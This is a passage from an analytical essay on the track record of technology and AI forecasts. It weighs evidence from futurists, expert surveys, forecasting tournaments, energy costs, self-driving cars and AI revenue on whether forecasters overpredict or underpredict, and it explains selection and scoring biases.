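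The 187 undated forecasts shouldn't all be counted as overoptimism about technology. Most of the sample concerned subjects such as population, the economy and energy, where a figure that no country ever reached doesn't necessarily reflect too much optimism about an invention. The timing table groups the forecasts by method, not subject, so it doesn't show the results for technology forecasts alone. Still, if even half of the undated forecasts were overpredictions, the apparent balance would disappear.

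Mullins also concluded that every method did better than guessing, which had an estimated success rate of 21%, but the statistical test doesn't support this. The test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. Expert judgment had a success rate of 17%, which is below the rate for guessing, though the difference could be due to chance.

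In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study he had commissioned. One of his objections is that Mullins read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which gives odd results when the forecaster meant something else. More broadly, he argues that old forecasts are often too vague to score. For example, Gordon and Helmer's experts predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but didn't specify how many people would have access. Early computer networks met the forecast on time if wide access means thousands of people, but the forecast was decades too early if it means billions.

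Muehlhauser found other gaps in the record that matter for correcting AI forecasts. The old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident they were in the forecasts that failed. They also had little reason to be careful, since even the most prominent forecasting exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results. Without a simple baseline, such as a poll from the same year or an extended trend line, a high success rate may mean only that the forecasts were easy.

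### Japan's surveys of experts

Japan has one of the longest series of technology forecasts. About every five years since 1970, the government has asked experts when each of a long list of technical advances will happen, up to 30 years ahead. These are Delphi surveys, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

During the ninth Delphi survey, in 2009 and 2010, assessors reassessed the topics from the first five. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70% had come true at least in part, most of them only partly. About two decades after the first survey, 28% of its topics had been fully realised and another 36% partly. For the fifth survey, from 1991, the figures were 10% and 58%. The combined share hardly changed, but the fully realised share fell by almost two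 thirds.

In a 2026 evaluation of the transport topics in these surveys, the average realisation rate was much lower, at no more than 25%. Transport forecasts may be less likely to come true because new vehicles need roads, factories and permits as well as working technology. The gap may also come from stricter scoring of partial successes, since 25% would be ordinary for a Japanese survey if only complete successes counted.

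The realisation rates show only roughly whether forecasts were too early or too late. A topic still unrealised after 20 years may not be late, because the experts could have expected it in year 28, and a realised topic may have come ten years ahead of its forecast. For the surveys of the 1970s, the full 30 years had passed by the time of the ninth survey, so any topic still unrealised then was an overprediction. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, such a count can identify predicted advances that didn't happen, but not advances that came sooner than the experts expected.

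### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted a sample of people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked a consultancy called Arb Research to score their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had published outside fiction, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

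| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous cases | Same share, for what technology could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people generally expected at the time. Of the predictions rated hardest, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and judges the group as a whole mediocre but far from hopeless. He admits that there is no benchmark for "fine" and that readers have to judge the predictions' difficulty for themselves.

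All three writers were more accurate about what technology could do than in their predictions overall, which included its effects on the economy and culture. But most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Because the writers didn't choose those dates, these scores also don't show whether their predictions tended to be too early or too late.

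The mistaken forecasts that Karnofsky quotes from Asimov and Clarke tended to overestimate progress. Asimov expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two in the air by 2014, and Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. But some of the successful forecasts were about what would not happen. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014. Heinlein also got credit for predicting that nobody would travel in time, though that was an easy prediction.

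Dan Luu reviewed futurists from Wikipedia's list and judged them much more harshly. He rated Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and Patrick Dixon's 10%, and found several other futurists' predictions too vague to score. A post that shares his review, *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, presents it as a direct answer to Karnofsky and Arb, on the grounds that the futurists' poor record should lower our confidence in today's long-range predictions.

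Some of the disagreement comes from choosing different forecasters, but assessors also score the same forecaster differently, as they did with Kurzweil. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 were judged about evenly split between true and false, while for 2019 the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

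Gavin Leech of Arb says he often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realised that it had come true under another name. For that reason, someone scoring old forecasts might count modern equivalents, which will produce more successes than holding the writer to the exact words. Neither approach is obviously wrong, but the generous one makes it easy to count almost any forecast as correct.

Luu's explanation of the failures does point to overprediction. He argues that Kurzweil assumed exponential growth almost everywhere and rounded the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The only forecaster with a perfect record in Luu's review is the economist Bryan Caplan, who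 mostly bet against other people's bold predictions. We would expect this if bold predictions are usually too bold, although Caplan also chose his bets.

*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that futurists judge fairly well what will become technically possible but expect it too early, while educated opinion greatly underrates what will be possible. These are one reader's impressions after tracking down many old predictions, and the post says a systematic survey would be needed. If they are right, the claim that technology forecasters overpredict applies to enthusiasts but not to the educated public. AI forecasters divided in much the same way in 2025 and 2026, when company leaders promised too much and surveyed researchers expected too little.

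None of these studies can count inventions that nobody forecast, because they start from published forecasts. Such omissions are in effect underpredictions. A commenter on the post wrote that predicting something and getting less is forgivable, but that futurists failed to predict home computers, the web and antibiotics at all. Another replied that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story. Others doubted that fiction should count, because writers published so much of it that almost any invention will match some story.

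### Early forecasts about AI

Some of the most famous overpredictions are about AI itself. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the timing ratio is 4. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still couldn't in 2026, so the ratio is already above 3. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

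Muehlhauser checked the original sources for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it in retelling. For example, the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop said that a selected group of scientists could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems, but people now joke that they planned to solve intelligence in one summer. Another often cited example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him.

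Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the founders. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and they were roughly split between 20, 50 and more than 50 years. The 20-year estimate was clearly too early, but the 50-year estimate, which meant 2022, no longer looks unreasonable.

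The overprediction in early AI was large, but it came mainly from a few prominent people. The subject alone doesn't explain the recent underprediction, because some of the field's founders once overpredicted several-fold. Anyone who expects underprediction to continue needs to explain what changed between Simon's time and the deep-learning era.

### The cost of clean energy

Energy costs are the clearest counterexample to the idea that technology always disappoints. Cost forecasts are also easier to score than forecasts of inventions. A cost has a value every year, so a researcher can compare it with the forecast without judging whether an event has happened, and no forecast is left out because the event never came.

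*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) tests experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six technologies against the actual costs. It also tests simple models that extend past cost trends, either over time or as total production grows. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, but both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

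Solar power is the extreme case of forecasts underestimating progress. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected about 2,900 projections of how fast its cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and was never above 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

These rates can be turned into a timing ratio. At 2.6% a year, costs fall by 23% in ten years:

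1 − 0.974¹⁰ ≈ 0.23

At 15% a year, a fall of 23% takes about 1.6 years:

ln(0.77) ÷ ln(0.85) ≈ 1.6

The ratio is therefore about 0.16, slightly lower than for the forecast that AI would pass 50% on the MATH benchmark by 2025. The projections came from a limited number of energy models with similar assumptions, so they amount to far fewer than 2,900 independent errors. But the size of the error shows that several-fold underprediction also happens outside AI.

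Meng and colleagues suspect that widespread policy support and changes in the energy market helped lower costs faster than past trends implied. That would explain why the trend models, which don't account for new policies, also underestimated the decline. But planners overpredicted the growth of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so clean energy as a whole did not beat its forecasts.

### How much of "mostly overpredicted" survives?

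The methods of scoring differ in which errors they can detect:

| Method of scoring | Result | Can it detect events that came early? | Can it detect events that never came? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 2000 (Albright) | About 45% right | No | Yes |
| Within 30% of the forecast wait (Mullins) | 37% right for technology | Only as failures | Only as failures |
| Timing error (Fye and colleagues, Mullins) | Early and late about equally common | Yes | No |
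| Realisation of survey topics (Japan) | About 70% at least partly right | No | Yes |
| Cost in a given year (Meng and colleagues) | Progress mostly underestimated | Yes | Does not arise |

The usual claim that forecasters are too optimistic holds up best for lists of bold inventions. Kahn and Wiener were confident about 100 innovations, and more than half failed to appear on time. Kurzweil and the founders of AI were also too optimistic, often badly so. Outside computing, there is good reason to doubt a forecast that a striking new invention is "very likely" within 30 years.

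There is little sign that the technologies that did arrive usually came later than forecast. The defence studies found no bias toward early or late arrival, and in the 2018 sample the average event came slightly earlier than forecast. The claim that technology is "mostly overpredicted" is false for the cost of solar power and doubtful for computing, where most of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true. It fairly describes what enthusiasts promised, but it is too broad as a general rule about technology.

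The long record also helps much less with the size of a correction than with its direction. Most of these studies give a success rate, which can't be converted into a number of years. The timing studies do give years, but they leave out whatever never happened, and nothing in them supports a rule such as "double the forecast wait". The record gives a forecaster some reason to put a higher probability on an Automated Coder arriving much later than Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028, or never, but it doesn't provide a measured delay to add to that date.

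## Does the direction of error depend on what is being forecast?

Most forecasts in the deep-learning record are about what AI systems would be able to do, such as their test scores. The long record also contains many forecasts about what people would build, buy and use. The direction of error might therefore differ between the two records because forecasters were answering different questions, even if AI is not an unusual technology. In that case, whether a forecast is about AI would be the wrong basis for choosing its reference class.

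A *capability forecast* is about what a system will be able to do, and an *adoption forecast* is about its use, its sales or its effect on society. "Software will read chest scans as accurately as specialists by 2030" is a capability forecast. "Half of all hospitals will use such software by 2030" is an adoption forecast, and its date has two parts:

adoption date = date the capability arrives + time from capability to use

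A forecaster can underpredict a capability and overpredict its adoption. Suppose someone expects the software to arrive in ten years and hospitals to adopt it two years later. It arrives in five years, but hospitals take another twelve to adopt it. The timing ratio is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 for the capability and 17 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.4 for its adoption. If hospitals had taken only a year, both ratios would have been 0.5.

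The two records also differ in who made the forecasts and how far ahead those people were forecasting. The most useful evidence comes from panels that forecast several kinds of outcome over the same few years, because neither the forecasters nor the time horizon can then explain why errors differ between outcomes.

### The same forecasters on AI and clean energy

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

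The probabilities they gave to what actually happened show how far both groups underestimated AI:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

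Better language models led to all four surprises, and MATH and MMLU had already surprised forecasters in the Hypermind contest, so the four aren't separate.

On clean energy, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

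Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on all of these questions. Their caution made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate about AI, and the two groups did about equally well over all the resolved questions. Moving all the superforecasters' dates later would have improved their energy forecasts and made their AI forecasts worse, while moving them earlier would have done the opposite.

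The superforecasters provide the better test. The institute compared them with experts who answered questions in their own fields, so the AI experts and the energy experts may have been different people.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't beat the extended trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts of MATH scores. Still, the result gives forecasters a reason to check a trend line before they correct their judgment based on anyone's past errors.

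The tournament can't show whether the direction of error depended on the technology or on the kind of outcome being forecast. AI did better than forecast on test scores and a contest result, whereas energy technologies did worse than forecast on the price of a product and the amount of gas that working plants captured. To separate the two explanations, we need forecasts of different kinds of outcome for the same technology.

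### Different outcomes within AI

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned such a set of forecasts from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the AI Progress Tournament had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines where each result fell within the crowd's forecast. For example, if the crowd gave an 80% chance that a score would be below 70, a result of exactly 70 falls at the 80th percentile. When forecasts have no overall bias, the results spread evenly across the percentiles.

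For all 69 questions together, Prieto found no evidence of bias. When he separated them by type, he found errors in opposite directions:

- Forecasters underpredicted benchmark scores.
- They overpredicted computing power and the number of research papers.
- They slightly overpredicted economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

Splitting forecasts about AI by type of outcome changes how often each kind of error occurs, so they are not what Salmon calls a homogeneous class. Someone who looked only at the pooled result would have concluded that the forecasts needed no correction.

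This doesn't yet show that forecasters overpredict the adoption of AI, because none of these question types measures its use. The questions on computing power partly concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Prieto raises both problems, and notes that most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Still, when the crowd expected too much, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

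A newer survey includes measures closer to use. The publication AI Digest asked people at the end of 2024 to forecast AI's progress over the following year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, counted 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
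|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

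The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear overprediction and two underpredictions, perhaps partly because the respondents expected unusually fast AI progress. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such a group is less likely to underpredict than the superforecasters of 2022 were.

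The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result and the median after it was about 10% too high, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

Many respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained it, the lowest share for any question.

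They made the opposite error about public concern, as did the AI Futures Project. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group says its biggest predictive error in *AI 2027* was about public attention to AI, though it wonders whether it chose a good measure. Asking people to name the single most important problem is a demanding test of concern, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still answer "inflation". By mid-2026 the group had also seen no sign that the Chinese Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and heavily prioritised computing power, as it does in the scenario.

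### Cars and radiologists

The best-known failed forecasts of the deep-learning era are about cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that company executives made around 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that 18 of them had fallen due and none had come true. For a 2017 forecast that the cars would arrive by 2020, the timing ratio had reached nearly 3 by the start of 2026 and was still rising.

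Brooks's account suggests that self-driving cars were late because the technology wasn't ready, though people often blame regulators and the public for holding it back. Waymo, the taxi service owned by Google's parent company, was carrying passengers without a driver in five American cities, but staff in a remote centre still told its cars what to do when they got stuck. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested human confirmation at once that they blocked junctions. A car that fails at one junction in ten is useless, even though a system with the same failure rate could get a high score on a test.

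The executives were also selling something. Brooks, who wasn't, predicted on 1 January 2018 that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but he won't count it because of the remote staff. If it does count, the executives overpredicted self-driving taxis and Brooks, the sceptic, underpredicted them.

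Brooks had no consistent bias about adoption elsewhere. He thought electric cars might reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Enthusiasts called that pessimistic, but the share in the first nine months of 2025 was under 8.5%. But he did not foresee that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would go from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. He says that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all of them.

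Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the other famous mistake. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists.

Hinton's remark combined a capability forecast with an adoption forecast. The adoption forecast, that there would be no work for new radiologists, was wrong. The capability forecast is harder to judge. Software matched specialists at some narrow tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of image. But even a correct forecast about reading images would not have been enough to predict what would happen to the job, because radiologists also choose which scan to take, notice things nobody asked about, discuss cases with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

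These two examples shouldn't count for much in estimating how often adoption forecasts fail, since people remember them because they failed so publicly. They do show that forecasts can be too high even when they look only a few years ahead, as the executives' did. The experts on the LEAP panel were also looking only a few years ahead, but the Forecasting Research Institute found within weeks that their forecast for a hard programming test was much too low. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Nobody has tested whether the direction of error changes at the 20- or 30-year horizons common in the long record.

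### Does revenue follow the rule?

The cases so far suggest that forecasters underpredict capability and overpredict adoption. Epoch AI quotes a version of this rule from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that AI models become more impressive as fast as the bulls predict but more useful only as fast as the bears predict. If the rule is right, forecasters should have overpredicted revenue, which measures what customers pay to use AI.

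Respondents to the AI Digest survey underpredicted AI revenue by almost half. Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, expected $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts were somewhat too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue, "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

Part of the respondents' error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest told them that revenue stood at $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a growth rate, as Cotra thinks she did, their error splits into two factors:

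total error: 30.4 ÷ 16 = 1.9

outdated start: 6.4 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 1.36

growth underpredicted: (30.4 ÷ 6.4) ÷ (16 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.4

The two factors are about equally large and multiply to give the total, 1.36 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9. So the survey result makes people's forecasts of AI revenue growth look worse than they were, but people did underpredict it. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, and the actual figure was almost 4.8-fold.

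Revenue exceeded forecasts again in 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion a year by December. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic alone rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI at $50 billion in October, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) put Anthropic at $81 billion in November. Together that is $131 billion without xAI, which is above Cotra's median but well within her range. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026, compared with Anthropic's $81 billion.

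These totals are rough. When customers buy AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, so Anthropic's figures look larger by comparison. According to Mills's headline, earlier reports had overstated OpenAI's revenue by $20 billion. But You and Bye's total for August already used a figure of just over $40 billion for OpenAI, so the correction doesn't remove the growth.

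Not all forecasts were too low. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue of roughly $100 billion a year in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* records revenue as well below that figure, based on spring 2026 reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI and up to $20 billion for Anthropic. By August, the two companies' combined revenue had passed $100 billion. The same forecast could therefore have been judged clearly too high in spring and roughly right a few months later.

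Revenue is an exception to the rule because "adoption" covers very different processes. A software company can start paying for a better coding model on the day it comes out, without waiting for a new road or permit. The time from capability to use in the formula for adoption dates is then close to zero, so forecasters who underpredict the capability will also underpredict revenue. You and Bye suggest this happened when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and coding agents became good enough for many more uses. Revenue can also rise without many new users if existing customers pay much more, so it is a poor measure of how widely people use AI.

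The surge may not last. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's release and then tripled in 2024, a slowdown that You and Bye point out. Ehsan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply. If forecasters extend 2026's growth rate, their next revenue forecasts could be too high.

### Where an Automated Coder fits

The Automated Coder is closer to a capability milestone than its definition might suggest, because the leading AI company only has to prefer the AI to its engineers, not lay them off. The company also builds the AI, so it can start using it almost at once. The slow adoption that made forecasts about radiologists fail is therefore a weak reason to move Kokotajlo's date later.

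Benchmark scores aren't a perfect guide either, because the AI would have to do an engineer's whole job. A closer measure is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that *AI 2027* had forecast more uplift to AI research than had occurred, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. The scenario's forecasts of computing power were mostly on pace. By November, the group's estimate of uplift had risen above the scenario's forecast.

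Uplift is also much harder to measure than revenue or a test score. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. A later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. With estimates this far apart, nobody can yet say whether forecasters usually expect too much uplift or too little.

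The table gives the usual direction of error for each kind of outcome. A blank cell means that no study measured it.

| Outcome | Forecasts about AI since 2012 | Forecasts about other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Mostly underprediction; nearly right in the AI Digest survey | |
| Date when a system can first do something | Underprediction for language and mathematics; overprediction for some physical tasks | No clear direction for events that happened; overprediction for lists of bold inventions |
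| Cost of the technology | | Underprediction of progress for solar power; overprediction for green hydrogen |
| Computing power | Overprediction on Metaculus; about right in *AI 2027* | |
| Number of research papers | Overprediction | |
| Value of technology companies | Slight overprediction, possibly chance | |
| Revenue | Mostly underprediction | |
| Large-scale use in the physical world | Overprediction by car executives | Overprediction for carbon capture |
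| Loss of jobs | Overprediction in one famous case | |
| Public concern | Overprediction | |

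## Could selection and scoring have produced the two records?

Suppose forecasters predict when AI will reach each of 100 milestones, and they get the chances exactly right. Every milestone has the same chance of happening in any given year, about 3.4%, which makes the median wait 20 years. The share that should have happened after t years is

share = 1 − 0.5^(t/20)

After five years this comes to 1 − 0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.16, so about 16 milestones have happened, all at least 15 years before their median date. Anyone who checks only those 16 will conclude that the forecasters badly underpredicted AI, even though nothing was wrong with the forecasts. The typical timing ratio among the 16 is about 0.12, lower than the 0.2 for Hypermind's forecast of MATH scores.

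| Years since the forecast | Happened before the median date | Happened after it | Not yet happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 0 | 84 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 47 | 3 |

Half of all events should happen after their median date, so after 20 years half of the milestones in the same forecasts have not happened. Someone who treats each date as a deadline will report that 50% of the predictions failed, which can make the forecasts look much too bold. By year 40, half of the late milestones have happened.

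The scorer can avoid both mistakes by picking a date and counting how many of the 100 milestones have happened by then. The forecasts implied 16 by year five, and 16 happened. If 40 had happened, the forecasts would have been too late, and if only three had, they would have been too early. This method needs a probability for year five, but many forecasters give only a median, so the scorer has to assume how the probability is spread over the years, as in the formula above.

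### Events that came early

Lehmann (2025) named the first of these mistakes in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. He simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster, who knew each event's exact chance of happening at any time but not when it would happen. For each event, the forecaster gave the probability that it would happen by a randomly chosen deadline.

Lehmann then checked the forecasts at ten points in time, using only the results known at each point. The forecasts looked too low at every check except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. Until a question's deadline passes, it can enter the data only as a "yes". For example, Metaculus asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They did so years earlier, so the question entered the data as a "yes" long before it could have entered as a "no".

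Lehmann found the same effect in real forecasts from Metaculus. By August 2024 the site had results for 2,018 yes-or-no events, including 35 whose deadlines had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The shift was small because almost all the deadlines had passed. In a collection of long-range AI forecasts, most deadlines are still ahead, so the bias could be much larger.

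Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found 41 questions that asked for a date, seven of which had been answered. Six of the seven events came earlier than forecast, five of them before the forecast's 25th percentile. These seven results suggest strong underprediction, but Dillon suspected a selection effect and checked all 41 questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the review. The midpoints of the probability ranges imply that about seven of those 11 should have happened, but only four had. The full set therefore suggests slight overprediction, though a dispute over one question could change the four to five.

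Dillon also looked at 41 short-range questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. He treats this as only weak evidence of overprediction because progress in AI affects many questions at once. Both results predate ChatGPT, so they can't rule out underprediction later.

### Which AI results are exposed?

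Questions about a test score on a set date avoid this bias once the date has passed, because they can be answered whether progress was fast or slow. They include Hypermind's questions for June 2022, the test-score questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI Digest's survey questions for the end of 2025, and the benchmark questions in which Prieto found underprediction. The forecasts on these questions still show underprediction overall, with very large errors in 2022 and much smaller ones in the AI Digest survey.

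Forecasts of the first date on which AI will do something are exposed. In 2016 researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 50 years, and it took ten at most. If the yearly chance were constant and the median correct, an event would come that soon about 13% of the time:

1 − 0.5^(10/50) ≈ 0.13

The 2024 forecast of about 29 years for a Millennium-type problem implies about a 5% chance of a solution within two years. Such results are surprising, but a survey with dozens of milestones should produce a few. Picking out those few afterwards and calculating their timing ratios will greatly exaggerate the survey's error.

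Some forecasts of test scores are subject to the same bias. The LEAP experts expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. AI had already passed that score by 2026, so we know the forecast was too low. If progress had stalled, we couldn't score the forecast until 2030.

Counting every milestone is a fairer way to score the surveys of AI researchers. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, did this for the 2016 survey. He estimated that the researchers' forecasts implied about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and he judged that ten had happened. He also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gaps between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. In the corrected version of his analysis, the actual forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer and 0.29 if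 every wait had been 1.5 times shorter, so a correction of this size in either direction would have made the survey's near-term forecasts less accurate.

The 2022 survey still looks bad after the same treatment, though less bad than the usual summary suggests. Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late, but none could have been late, because he was counting in 2023 and the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. Selection doesn't explain why so many came early, though. Twenty-nine of the 32 milestones were still unmet when the survey went out. If each had a constant yearly chance of being met that matched its median date, about one of the 29 should have been met in the next three months, but ChatGPT alone met five. Because a single model met all five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

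People also choose when to look back at old forecasts, and they tend to do so after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make a worse forecaster look better. In its simulation, each outcome is partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knows the predictable part perfectly, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's forecasts. Over 10,000 outcomes, the first forecaster is off by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But in the highest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster is off by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16.

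Reviews of forecasts written just after a leap in AI will favour whoever always predicts leaps. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For AI, that means checking all forecasts of rapid progress, including those for years when little changed.

### Benchmarks built to be hard

Researchers usually build new benchmarks from tasks that current systems do badly, since a test that every system passes can't measure progress. Forecasters therefore mostly predict scores that start low and have a lot of room to rise.

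A low starting score doesn't by itself bias a forecast, because the forecaster can see it, but it can leave much more room for the forecast to be too low than too high. When Steinhardt's contest opened, the best MATH score was about 7%, and the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. Because a record can't fall, the forecast could be at most about 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. Even if the median forecasts were perfect, with half of the results falling below them, the average error in points would tend to show underprediction. Prieto's percentiles avoid this problem.

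The way researchers choose benchmark questions can bias forecasts if forecasters overlook it. Some benchmarks keep only questions that a particular model got wrong. Part of that model's failure was specific to it, so a different model will tend to score higher even if it is no more capable overall. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this kind of filtering with 18 language models. The filtered tests were harder for all of them, but especially for models built on the same base as the filtering model. A forecaster who took the filtering model's score as the starting level would expect too little from the next model.

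The same experiments also found that filtering favoured questions whose answers human annotators disagreed on, which has an effect in the opposite direction. If the official answers to some of those questions are doubtful, scores may level off well below 100%, and a forecaster who expects a nearly perfect score will overpredict.

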